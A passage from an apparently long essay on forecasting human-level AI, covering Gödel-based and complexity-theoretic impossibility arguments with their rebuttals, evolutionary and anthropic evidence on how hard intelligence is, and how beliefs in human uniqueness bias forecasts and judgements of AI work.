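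Some recent writers who apply Gödel's theorem to AI accept the objection that humans are finite too. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) concedes that it is essentially right. If we model human mathematical reasoning as a formal system, the same theorems apply to it. Turing made much the same point in 1950, when he wrote that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect has no such limits.

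Chalmers has a different reply, which works even if Lucas and Penrose are right. Penrose thinks that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but these processes are physical, so engineers might build a machine that uses them. This reply defends the possibility of human-level machines, but not most current timelines, which assume that ordinary computers are enough. Chalmers replies similarly to Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who argued in 1972 that the mind doesn't work by following explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Dreyfus was criticising the main AI method of his day. Today's neural networks learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, so his argument doesn't apply to them in the same way.

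Gödel's theorem didn't rule out any AI result of the past two years. Under the theorem, a consistent system can't prove one particular kind of statement about itself, and few jobs would ever require such a proof. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is written in Lean, a formal system, so the theorem didn't prevent a machine from finding it. Penrose also held the broader belief that mathematicians depend on an insight computers lack. That suggested machines would struggle with the hardest problems in mathematics, which now looks wrong.

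Other impossibility theorems are also less restrictive than they sound. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) proves that no computable procedure can certify without error which systems are AGI. A company could still build an AGI without a perfect test for one. Similarly, Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can work out for every program whether it will eventually stop, but programmers can still write programs that stop.

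### Can anyone model a mind?

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that AGI is impossible, and they do so without appealing to souls or Gödel sentences. They are strict materialists and accept that a computer could run a model of the brain if we had one. But they argue that we can never get one, because people and their surroundings are complex systems, which keep changing in ways that mathematics can only partly capture. Their objection is therefore relevant to the third premise as well as the second.

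Their argument relies on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over a long time for one individual is the same as the average across many individuals at one time. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. These average 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has multiplied their money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, the average wealth of players who started with $100 is in theory about $13,150, because a few of them become extremely rich. A typical player, with 50 wins and 50 losses, has 52 cents. Someone who knew only the average would badly misjudge how any one player was likely to do.

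Machine learning has a related problem. A model's error on examples like those it was trained on is a good guide to its future error only if future cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition, because people keep creating situations that no past sample contains, so a model that did well in training may do badly afterwards.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that a model has no guarantee of coping with the future, but this doesn't show that it will fail. A shopkeeper has also learned only from the past and has no guarantee of coping with next year's customers, yet shopkeepers often manage. Landgrebe and Smith would say that people adapt spontaneously in a way that no algorithm can, but this is the conclusion they need to prove, and the mathematics of ergodicity doesn't prove it.

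Landgrebe and Smith are more persuasive when they criticise some of the arguments for AGI. One argument relies on a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as we like. They point out that this proves a suitable network exists but doesn't show whether training will find it. Another relies on the physicist David Deutsch's principle that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. They call this a conjecture, and add that simulating a brain would require knowing the equations and the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles. Nobody can measure that starting state, so even if every physical process can be simulated, it doesn't follow that people can emulate a brain. Chalmers moves from the first claim to the second rather quickly.

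They also say that an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only a single path of a non-ergodic system and wouldn't predict how an open environment will develop. But a human worker is also such a path and can't predict the environment either, so a machine that did no better would still be as capable as a person. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), a reply to their earlier book, argues that they show at most that AGI is impossible in practice with current mathematics, and that a perfect model of the mind may not be necessary. Deep Blue, for example, beat Kasparov without a perfect model of how people play chess.

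AI's high benchmark scores seem to count against Landgrebe and Smith's position, so they spend much of their paper questioning the scores. One of their main examples is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the best models scored about 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it was released. That benchmark uses code that wasn't public, but Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its tasks are also harder.

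Memorised solutions make a score too high, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct programs, which makes it too low. Memorisation also can't explain some of the evidence. No proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed for a model to memorise, and memorisation is unlikely to explain the marks that models earned on the Epoch AI staff's own work.

Landgrebe and Smith rule out a machine that copes with open-ended situations as well as people do. No one has built one. The AI-run online businesses lost money, and the models failed to meet Epoch's standard for an employee. Both results fit Landgrebe and Smith's theory, but we'd also expect them from a technology that is still improving. The café is harder to reconcile with the theory, because running it was open-ended and the agent coped with a fair amount of it. Andon Labs also attributed the missed bread orders to the model's limited memory.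 If models with better memory run shops for longer before things go wrong, it will become harder to argue that a mathematical barrier causes the failures.

### A proof that learning to behave like a human is intractable

The third premise is that people can find a way to build the machine, and it doesn't follow from the other two. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are also possible in principle. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, so they agree that a program with human abilities could exist. But they say they have proved that nobody can find one by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

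Their proof is about an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The data are pairs (s, b) of a situation and something a human might do in it. From a large set B of possible behaviours, some smaller set B_s is appropriate in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that meets a very low standard:

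P(the program's behaviour is in B_s) ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Random guessing would score |B_s| / |B|, which is 1% if 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are appropriate. The program has to beat this score by a margin ε(n), where n is the length of the description of a situation. The margin can be tiny and can shrink as descriptions get longer, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia's chance of finding such a program can be just as small.

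van Rooij and colleagues prove that this problem is intractable, which means that the time it takes grows out of control as n increases. As an illustration, a method that needs n³ steps takes a million steps when n is 100, and a computer that does a billion steps a second would finish in a thousandth of a second. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps would take the same computer about 40 trillion years.

The proof works by contradiction, using a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. In this puzzle, we get sample strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1, and a promise that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. We have to say which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is NP-hard, and almost all computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

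Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could give it the samples from the puzzle, with the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", and test the program it produces on new samples. If the program does better than chance, a perfect program must exist, because under the puzzle's rules nothing can beat chance otherwise. If several attempts all fail to beat chance, then almost certainly no perfect program exists. We would have solved an NP-hard puzzle quickly, so no such method can exist.

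The proof's weak point is its assumption about the data. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that Ingenia's data begin as examples of human behaviour, but in the proof itself they can come from any source that a fast program could sample from. The learning method therefore also has to cope with patterns that look nothing like human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues have proved that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short, fast program could produce, which computer scientists have known roughly since the 1980s. Their proof doesn't show whether human behaviour is one of the patterns that a fast method can learn.

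Guerzhoy shows that the proof must contain an error by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show. The same argument would then show that no machine can learn to classify these photographs in a realistic time, but a neural network learned to do so in 2012. The argument would also rule out learning to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than medium grey.

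Human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players make legal moves, and people mostly write grammatical sentences. By contrast, the output of a good encryption method looks random to anyone without the key, even though a fast program generated it. A problem can be hard in the worst case but easy in the cases that matter, and van Rooij and colleagues haven't shown that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

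Guerzhoy argues that the proof can't be repaired by pointing out that people can carry out encryption themselves, which might seem to show that human behaviour contains some unlearnable patterns. He replies that people have limited working memory and usually need pen and paper for anything that complicated. If the data include what they write down along the way, the pattern may be much easier to learn. If the data leave out a secret key, no method can predict the result, but the person's colleagues couldn't predict it either, and we don't consider them less intelligent for that.

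A learning method also has built-in tendencies to look for some patterns before others, which researchers call its inductive biases. The network that learned ImageNet, for instance, looks for the same small features everywhere in a picture, which suits natural images. Children presumably have biases that suit human behaviour, since they learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the text a language model needs. Nobody knows whether engineers will find biases good enough for AGI. Guerzhoy says he hasn't proved they will, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable.

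The theorem is hard to test against real AI because it describes what happens as situations become ever more complex, and any actual model deals with situations of limited size. But van Rooij and colleagues also claimed that actual AI systems necessarily fail to meet even Ingenia's low standard and don't capture human behaviour "even approximately". This is hard to reconcile with how well language models predict human text. A model predicting the next word chooses from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 words and pieces of words, so random guessing would be right about once in 100,000 attempts. Models do far better than that, including on text written after their training ended.

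The team has not changed its view. In *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, a Radboud University article about a 2026 paper by van Rooij and Guest, van Rooij says that AI companies "won't even be able to get close" to human-level cognition, however much they spend, and will at best produce a decoy that looks impressive. A decoy could have fooled the judges who took GPT-4.5 for a person, since they had only five minutes, but a fake proof wouldn't have passed the checkers that confirmed the Riemann hypothesis.

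van Rooij and colleagues could answer that a machine may prove theorems in a way that is nothing like human thought. That may well be true, and it matters for psychologists who want to use AI models as stand-ins for people. But it also separates their theorem from the milestones that forecasters use. Ingenia's program has to do what a human would do. An AGI only has to do the work, and developers can train a model by rewarding proofs that check and programs that run, whether or not any human would have written them that way.

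## What the evolution of human intelligence says about difficulty

Natural selection produced human intelligence without planning it, because some random changes helped our ancestors leave more descendants. Engineers can plan, so it seems they should be able to produce intelligence faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, since birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people built aeroplanes.

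A single success by evolution is enough to show that human-level intelligence is possible, even if it was a fluke. Moravec wanted to show that building it isn't very hard either, and for that it matters how lucky evolution was. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, break the argument into four steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, it isn't extremely hard for evolution to produce human intelligence.
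3. If it isn't extremely hard for evolution, it isn't extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it isn't extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

Engineers have some advantages that support the third step. Natural selection favours whatever helps an animal to reproduce, which often has nothing to do with intelligence. Much of it has gone into immune systems that keep up with parasites, for instance, and it has to keep removing the same fatal mutations as they recur. Engineers can select for intelligence alone. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that confidence in engineers needs separate evidence, and that someone with enough of that evidence wouldn't need the argument from evolution. They spend most of their paper on the second step.

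### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Anyone who asks how likely human-level intelligence was to evolve must live on a planet where it did. This would be true even if it took extraordinary luck and almost no planet with life ever produced it. This is called an observation selection effect.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this, and Shulman and Bostrom compare two rules. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), people should treat themselves as a random pick from "the set of all observers in their reference class". The reference class is the group of observers they count themselves among, such as all intelligent beings that evolved. People who also accept the self-indication assumption (SIA) should, given that they exist, "favor hypotheses according to which many observers exist" over those with few, other things being equal.

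Suppose a universe has ten million planets suitable for life, and two hypotheses seem equally likely at the start: intelligence arises on one suitable planet in ten, or on one in a million. For simplicity, every civilisation has the same number of members.

| | One planet in ten | One planet in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 50% | 50% |
| Expected number of planets with intelligent life | 1,000,000 | 10 |
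| Share of intelligent beings who find that intelligence evolved on their planet | 100% | 100% |
| Probability using SSA alone | 50% | 50% |
| Probability using SIA as well | 99.999% | 0.001% |

Under SSA alone, our existence does not favor either hypothesis, because both imply that all intelligent beings will observe what we observe. Our existence would count against the second hypothesis only if that hypothesis made a universe without intelligent life likely, and with ten million planets the chance of such a universe is only about 1 in 22,000. Under SIA, our existence raises the odds of the first hypothesis relative to the second by a factor of 100,000, because the first implies 100,000 times as many observers.

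Both rules have consequences that are hard to accept. Anyone who uses SIA and gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us has to become certain that we live in one, without any astronomical evidence. SSA leads to a different odd conclusion. Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. If you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms, and your reference class is everyone God created, you should be 99% sure of heads under SSA but only 50% sure under SIA.

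A forecaster who accepts SIA has strong support for the second step of the argument. However, SIA favours hypotheses with many observers who see what we see, including a planet where intelligence arrived late and a sky with no sign of aliens. It therefore doesn't favour intelligence so common that aliens would have settled Earth before us. A forecaster who is unwilling to rely on SIA needs evidence that the selection effect didn't guarantee we would see.

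### Clever animals on other branches

The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved once, among our own ancestors. People could have existed on a planet where every other animal was stupid, but on Earth several of our distant relatives solve problems well. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. The lineage of crows and ravens split from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow called Betty, with no training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. According to the review *Time in mind*, cuttlefish can recall the circumstances in which they learned something, although they have no hippocampus, the structure that mammals rely on for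 such memories.

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve the same trait, is evidence about how easily that trait evolves, even under the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Suppose that, among planets with intelligent observers, problem-solving like a crow's evolves outside the observers' own lineage on either one planet in ten or one in a million. Finding it on Earth multiplies the odds of the first possibility over the second by 100,000.

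Researchers disagree about how independent these lineages are. Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, points out that animals that evolved eyes separately diverged only about 500 million years ago, after some 3.5 billion years of shared history had already given them the same genes and light-sensitive proteins. Dolphins and people likewise inherited a head, a small brain and the genes that adjust its growth from a common ancestor 85 million years ago. Lineweaver concludes that we can't expect the same result from aliens, who wouldn't share that inheritance.

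The objection is weaker against AI than against aliens, because engineers can copy what the animals inherited. It would still be serious if the animals had inherited something that took enormous luck to evolve and that nobody has managed to copy. Shulman and Bostrom mention the neuron as a candidate, since in their account nervous systems evolved only once. Today's AI models can prove theorems and write software using very crude imitations of neurons, so a hidden subtlety in real neurons is probably not the main obstacle.

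Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, question whether crows and apes have evolved the same abilities. Psychologists test animals for abilities they know from people, such as planning and self-control, and try to control for differences in the animals' senses and bodies. Barton and Barrett think that an animal's intelligence can't be separated from how it senses and moves, so similar scores may come from very different abilities. If they are right, Betty's hook shows that evolution can easily produce a capable crow, but not necessarily that it can easily produce something that would develop into a human mind. Shulman and Bostrom concede a similar point when they compare animal brains to chess programs, which beat people at chess but can't easily be extended to anything else.

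### Carter's hard steps

The dates of past events are a different kind of evidence. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and in roughly another billion years the brightening Sun will make it too hot for complex life. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter, who then thought Earth had several billion years left, asked how long evolution would need on average to produce intelligence on a planet like ours. If it usually needed much less time than the planet has, we should have appeared early. If it needed about as long as the planet has, that would be a strange coincidence, because how fast a star ages has nothing to do with biology. Carter therefore concluded that it usually needs far longer. On most planets time runs out first, and the rare successes tend to come late, as ours did.

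Carter supposed that the delay comes from a few hard steps, evolutionary changes that were necessary for humans to exist and that each had to wait for a very unlikely event. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines a hard step as one that is "against the odds within the allowed time".

When a series of steps must be finished within a limited time, the hard steps in successful attempts take similar times, however hard they are. The economist Robin Hanson illustrated this with locks. Someone has an hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. Almost everyone fails, and we hear only from those who succeed. In one successful run the times were 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easy locks opened noticeably faster, but nobody could tell from the other three times that one lock was a hundred times harder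 than another. The times would look much the same if the hardest lock took a million years on average.

The time left over gives an estimate of how many hard steps there were. If a planet is habitable for a time L and intelligence needs n hard steps in sequence, then among the planets that succeed, the share that have finished by time t is

(t / L)ⁿ

and the average time left over is L / (n + 1). If Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years in total and has one billion left, this suggests four or five hard steps. The estimate is rough. With seven hard steps and 1.1 billion years left, a little over a fifth of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did, so seven is quite possible. With a hundred, only about one in three billion would have. Evolution can't have depended on a long series of miracles.

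Human intelligence in particular can't have needed many hard steps. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about 6 million years ago, a tiny part of Earth's history. If there were five hard steps and the arrival of human intelligence was the last, the chance that another also fell within those 6 million years is about 0.5%. Still, one hard step could be enough to stop engineers, and as with the locks, when it happened doesn't show how hard it was.

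In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues tried to estimate how difficult four transitions were: the origins of life, complex cells, sex and intelligence. They first assumed that the average wait for each could be anything from a few minutes to ten billion billion years, with every tenfold range equally likely. They then updated on the dates in the fossil record, allowing for the selection effect. The dates nearly rule out very short average waits, since a step that normally takes a million years wouldn't take a billion, but very long ones remain possible because any observers would have to live where the steps happened quickly. The probability that intelligence has a better than 1% chance of arising while a planet like Earth is habitable fell from 18% before the update to 0.03% after it.

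This result depends heavily on the starting assumptions. More than a third of the initial probability for each transition was on waits longer than ten billion years, and no date for a transition could remove it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge this and calculate that reaching even odds that intelligence has a better than 10% chance of arising would require ruling out average waits above about 4 billion years, a limit they consider unrealistic. They also find that SIA reverses their conclusion.

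Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, offer an explanation of our late arrival that needs no hard steps. People can't live permanently with less than about half of today's oxygen, and the air has reliably contained that much for only the last 9% of Earth's history. Perhaps intelligence evolved fairly soon after there was enough oxygen. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had tested a version of this idea by assuming that the last transitions couldn't start until there was enough oxygen and animals lived on land. This made short waits more likely, but over 60% of the probability stayed on rates that give intelligence less than a one in a trillion chance of evolving. The late rise in oxygen can therefore remove Carter's reason for believing in hard steps, but it doesn't show that there weren't any.

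Mills and colleagues also doubt that the supposed hard steps happened only once. Biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired the structures plants use for photosynthesis only once, more than a billion years ago. They then discovered that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had acquired its own about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had died out long ago, we would probably never have found out. A second origin of complex cells, or of life itself, would rule out extremely long waits for that step.

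Most of this dispute is about whether we are alone in the universe, and much of it has no bearing on AI. Even if life arises on only one planet in a trillion, that doesn't make AI harder to build, because engineers don't have to build a cell. The part of evolutionary history relevant to them starts with nervous systems.

### Hard to build, or seldom worth having?

Only one living species has human-level intelligence, but that doesn't necessarily mean it is hard to build. Elephants are the only animals with such long trunks, and this doesn't show that a hose is hard to make. Lineweaver uses elephants' noses to criticise the idea that evolution tends towards intelligence. If we choose a trait because one species has an extreme version of it, that species' ancestors will show a steady increase in the trait, while most other lineages stay much the same. Lineweaver takes the lack of change in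 other lineages as evidence that most animals were under no pressure to become more intelligent. If so, their failure to do so is weak evidence that they couldn't have.

Arold (2021), in *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, argues that other species could have evolved human-like intelligence, but that its harms normally outweigh its benefits. The human brain is roughly a scaled-up primate brain. It grew larger mainly because changes in how a few genes are regulated let the fast growth before birth continue into infancy. Arold suggests that the social and emotional complexity that comes with intelligence also harms intelligent animals. For example, capuchin monkeys are clever tool users, and their main cause of death is fighting each other. In Thailand, macaques that open shellfish with stones have eaten so many shellfish that the tools may stop being useful.

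These examples show that intelligence has disadvantages, but not that those disadvantages stopped other species from evolving human-level intelligence. Arold also grants that nobody can yet estimate how likely it was for all the necessary traits to come together in one animal. Alternatively, the first species to reach human-level intelligence may take over the niche and prevent a second from evolving. The first would then always be alone, however easy the final evolutionary steps were.

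If intelligence is rare because its benefits to animals seldom outweighed its burdens, that is encouraging for engineers, who don't have to build something that gathers its own food or survives a long childhood. A company will also keep an expensive model if customers pay for it. Engineers may have a harder problem if intelligence is rare because it needed an improbable combination of genes. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suggest that language could have begun through such a combination. This obstacle hasn't stopped engineers, since language models already write fluently, but the models learned from text that people wrote, whereas evolution had to produce language from scratch.

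### A limit on the search, but no date

Forecasters can use this evidence to set an upper limit on the size of the search needed to find human-level intelligence. Evolution on Earth went from the first nervous systems to humans in less than a billion years. If that took no great luck, a search of the same size should be enough, and forecasters can convert it into an upper bound on the computing power needed. If only one in a million such planets produces human-level intelligence, the search would have to be about a million times larger to be likely to work. The evidence from crows and octopuses makes extreme luck less likely early in that history, and the timing of hard steps allows at most one very lucky event in the last 6 million years.

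The limit applies to blind search, and engineers may need far less if they can copy brains or learn from what people have written. The fossil record doesn't show how much less, or how soon they will learn how to do it. The words "before long" in the fourth step therefore need evidence from outside evolution. Birds showed that flight was possible, but nobody in 1800 could have told from watching them that the aeroplane was about a century away.

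## How belief in human uniqueness changes a forecast

*Intelligent Machinery*, Alan Turing's 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, lists five reasons why people assumed that machines couldn't be intelligent. People were unwilling to admit that humanity could have "any rivals in intellectual power". Some felt that building such machines was irreverent. Machines had done only simple, repetitive jobs until about 1940, so people assumed that all machines were limited to such work. Gödel's theorem seemed to show that people could go beyond any machine in mathematics. And some thought that a machine's intelligence could only reflect its maker's, a view Turing compared to crediting a teacher with a pupil's discoveries.

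Turing called the first two reasons "purely emotional" and thought they didn't need refuting, though seeing the machines might change some people's minds. But someone who dislikes the idea of a rival may still be right that machines lack something. To judge that, we need to know exactly what they believe about human intelligence, because human exceptionalism covers several claims that affect a forecast in different ways.

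### Barriers, difficulty and ceilings

Some people believe that human intelligence differs in kind from anything a machine can have. This puts a cap on the probability that capable AI ever arrives. If c is the probability that such a barrier exists, and G(t) is the timeline on the assumption that it doesn't, the overall timeline is

F(t) = (1 − c) × G(t)

Suppose that Ben, the invented forecaster with a median of 2040, had assumed that there was no barrier. If he then decides that there is a 20% chance of one, his probability for 2040 falls from 50% to 40%, his median moves to about 2046, and his probability for any date cannot exceed 80%. This cap applies only to milestones that require whatever machines are supposed to lack. Someone certain that machines can never be conscious can leave a forecast of the Automated Coder unchanged, since an AI doesn't have to be conscious to write software.

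Other people think human-level machines are possible but extraordinarily hard to build. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), for example, describes AGI as possible and likely to come eventually, but gives a less than 1% chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all human work at human cost or less. This belief moves the forecast dates later without capping the probability that such machines are ever built.

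Believing that human intelligence is especially hard to build makes a forecast later, by an amount that depends on how fast the resources for AI research grow. Suppose human-level AI will take 1,000 times as much computing and research effort as a forecaster had assumed. If the effort available triples every year, the delay is ln 1,000 / ln 3, or about six years. If it grows by 20% a year, the delay is about 38 years. A forecaster who says only that intelligence is extremely hard to build hasn't given a reason for a particular date. Assuming this difficulty because intelligence is a human ability is human exceptionalism, but a forecaster who infers it from costs or from the failures of current models is making an ordinary engineering judgement.

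Another belief is that machines might equal people but could never surpass them. Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021), in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, argue that nothing in physics limits intelligence to the human level. We are intelligent compared to other animals, but brain size limits us, and our working memory handles only about 10 to 50 bits per second. Our capacity for abstract reasoning is probably less than 100,000 years old, so evolution has had little time to improve it. It would be a strange coincidence if human intelligence were the best any physical system could achieve.

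This shows that intelligence above the human level is possible, but not that engineers will soon achieve it. Korteling and colleagues themselves called human-like general intelligence "a goal on a far-off horizon", so people who reject human exceptionalism don't necessarily expect AGI soon.

A belief that machine intelligence can't exceed the human level rules out machines far more intelligent than people, but it needn't change the forecast date of AGI. It can change the forecast for a milestone with a demanding definition, such as the one the Forecasting Research Institute's panel considers, a system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. No human is that good at law, accounting and software engineering at once, so anyone who thinks a machine can't exceed the abilities of a single person should give this milestone a probability of zero.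 The limit can't apply to every individual task, because chess programs have played better than any human for years.

### When the test keeps moving

People can also discount a machine's achievement because the machine didn't do it the way a person would. Korteling and colleagues point out that rapid progress in AI has led people to keep redefining "real" intelligence as whatever only humans can do. They cite a definition of AI research as trying to get computers to do whatever people can still do better. Under that definition, a task stops counting once computers do it as well as people. A forecaster who defined intelligence this way would have to put the chance of intelligent machines at 0% for every future year, whatever the machines could do.

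Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) describes how people used chess as a proxy for thinking until Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, after which chess mattered much less in discussions of intelligence. When GPT-4.5 passed a version of Turing's test in 2025, the result barely made the news. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people dismiss each ability as merely mechanical once a machine has it, which preserves the distinction between machines and us.

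Money can also be at stake. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and in October 2025 the two companies agreed that a panel of experts would have to verify any announcement that it had. A panel that kept revising its idea of intelligence could postpone verification indefinitely.

Sometimes it is right to drop a test. People cared about chess because they thought playing it well required general intelligence. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play superbly without being able to do anything else, so it made sense to look for a better sign of general intelligence. But it would be a mistake to change the milestone being forecast. If an AI could do every job better and more cheaply than people, full automation of labour would have arrived, even if none of those jobs turned out to require what we had thought of as intelligence.

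Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, call one version of this mistake mechanistic chauvinism. A mechanistic chauvinist concludes that a model isn't really competent because its method differs from ours, even when it does as well as people or better. Suppose a language model has learned a general procedure for adding numbers that differs from the one people use. If the procedure also works on sums the model has never seen, then the model can add. A model that had only memorised a table of sums couldn't, because it would fail on any sum missing from the table. Millière and Rathkopf judge a method by whether it is general and flexible, and it can be both without resembling ours.

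Researchers have to begin with human abilities, because those are the ones we know best. But if they define an ability partly by the biological material that produces it, a silicon computer by definition can't have it, and no experiment could show otherwise.

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. They say we judge other people's intelligence by their behaviour and should do the same for machines, and they criticise sceptical hypotheses that "retreat before each new success". In the discussion below Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin defends paying attention to how a machine works. He objects that we also know other people have human brains. We can usually recognise fruit in a grocery store at a glance, but if we learned that many people had spent years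 making things that only look like fruit, we'd be right to check more carefully. Maudlin also points out that a large enough table of replies could answer anything typed into it, and nobody would call the table intelligent.

A forecaster can accept this argument and still count the machine's achievements. Knowing how a machine works helps us predict what it will do in new situations. If we suspect that a model has memorised its answers, we should expect it to fail on new questions, and we can test that by asking some. Once it has succeeded on enough varied new questions, the difference between its method and ours matters much less to a forecast. For example, a table that covered every possible conversation would be larger than the visible universe, but if it could be built, it could do a great deal of office work even though it only looked up its replies.

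A demanding test for AI isn't always biased in favor of humans. According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, Chen and colleagues complain that industry leaders set standards for AGI based on profitability, such as perfect reliability, that we don't apply to individual people. That is a reasonable complaint about a definition of intelligence. But several of the forecasters' milestones are explicitly about doing people's work at a competitive cost, and an AI's failure to run a shop is relevant to those. Someone could agree with everything Chen and colleagues say about bias and still think high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is decades away.

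Human-centred assumptions can also make people misread a machine's failures. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which people did better than language models at making verbs agree with distant subjects in complicated sentences. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received no examples. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on harder sentences.

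AI models solved puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?", but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Some took this as evidence that the models couldn't reason by analogy. Others replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models did badly unless they could run code. If the models only needed help with counting, a forecaster who expects reasoning by analogy to take decades will be badly wrong.

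### What the experiments measured

*The AI Effect* (Santoro and Monin, 2023) reports five studies, with 5,111 participants, that tested whether news about AI changes what people consider essential to being human. The psychologists first asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each of 20 attributes (Simmons, *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI*, 2023). Respondents saw only a small gap between humans and AI on ten of the attributes, such as using logic, using language and remembering things, and a large gap on the other ten, which included having a sense of humour, holding beliefs and feeling love.

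About 800 other people then read an article about either the AI revolution or trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to the attributes that people think AI lacks. Santoro and Monin had also expected them to give lower ratings to logic and language, but they didn't. In a later study, just mentioning advances in AI produced the effect. Santoro and Monin note in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that they collected their data before ChatGPT came out, so people who use AI every day may react differently.

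These participants gave more weight to love and humour but no less to logic, which is only part of what people mean by moving the goalposts. This change would affect a timeline only if a forecaster began to require such attributes of a machine, and none of the common milestones requires them.

Other researchers have studied how people judge what machines produce. Millet, Buehler and colleagues (2023), in *Defending humankind*, ran four experiments with 1,708 participants. In each, people compared two works of art after being told that a human had made one and an AI the other. In fact, both works always had the same kind of maker. Hedrih (2023), in *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable*, gives the details:

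| Participants | What they compared | Real maker |
|---|---|---|
| 206 Dutch students | Two pieces of music | AI |
| 298 UK residents | Two paintings | Human |
| 404 UK residents | Two paintings | AI |
| 800 UK residents | Two art posters | Not stated |

In all four experiments by Millet and colleagues, people felt less awe at work labeled as AI-made. In the third, the researchers also asked participants how strongly they believed that only humans can be creative, and found this bias only among those who believed it strongly. In the fourth, the bias was stronger in that group. This fits the idea that people were defending human uniqueness, but the researchers measured the belief rather than changing it, so something else about the people who held it may have caused the difference.

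The effect of the label doesn't seem to be fading. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports on 16 experiments by Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans with 27,491 participants over about two years. People gave poems and stories lower ratings when they thought an AI had written them. Reading about AI's impressive abilities beforehand didn't reliably reduce this effect. The lower ratings were best explained by people seeing the writing as less authentic, which is a reason to value it less but not to think that a machine can't write. But in one experiment with 3,590 participants, the label also lowered ratings when people were supposed to judge qualities such as coherence and logic. A forecaster with the same bias would underestimate what AI can already do.

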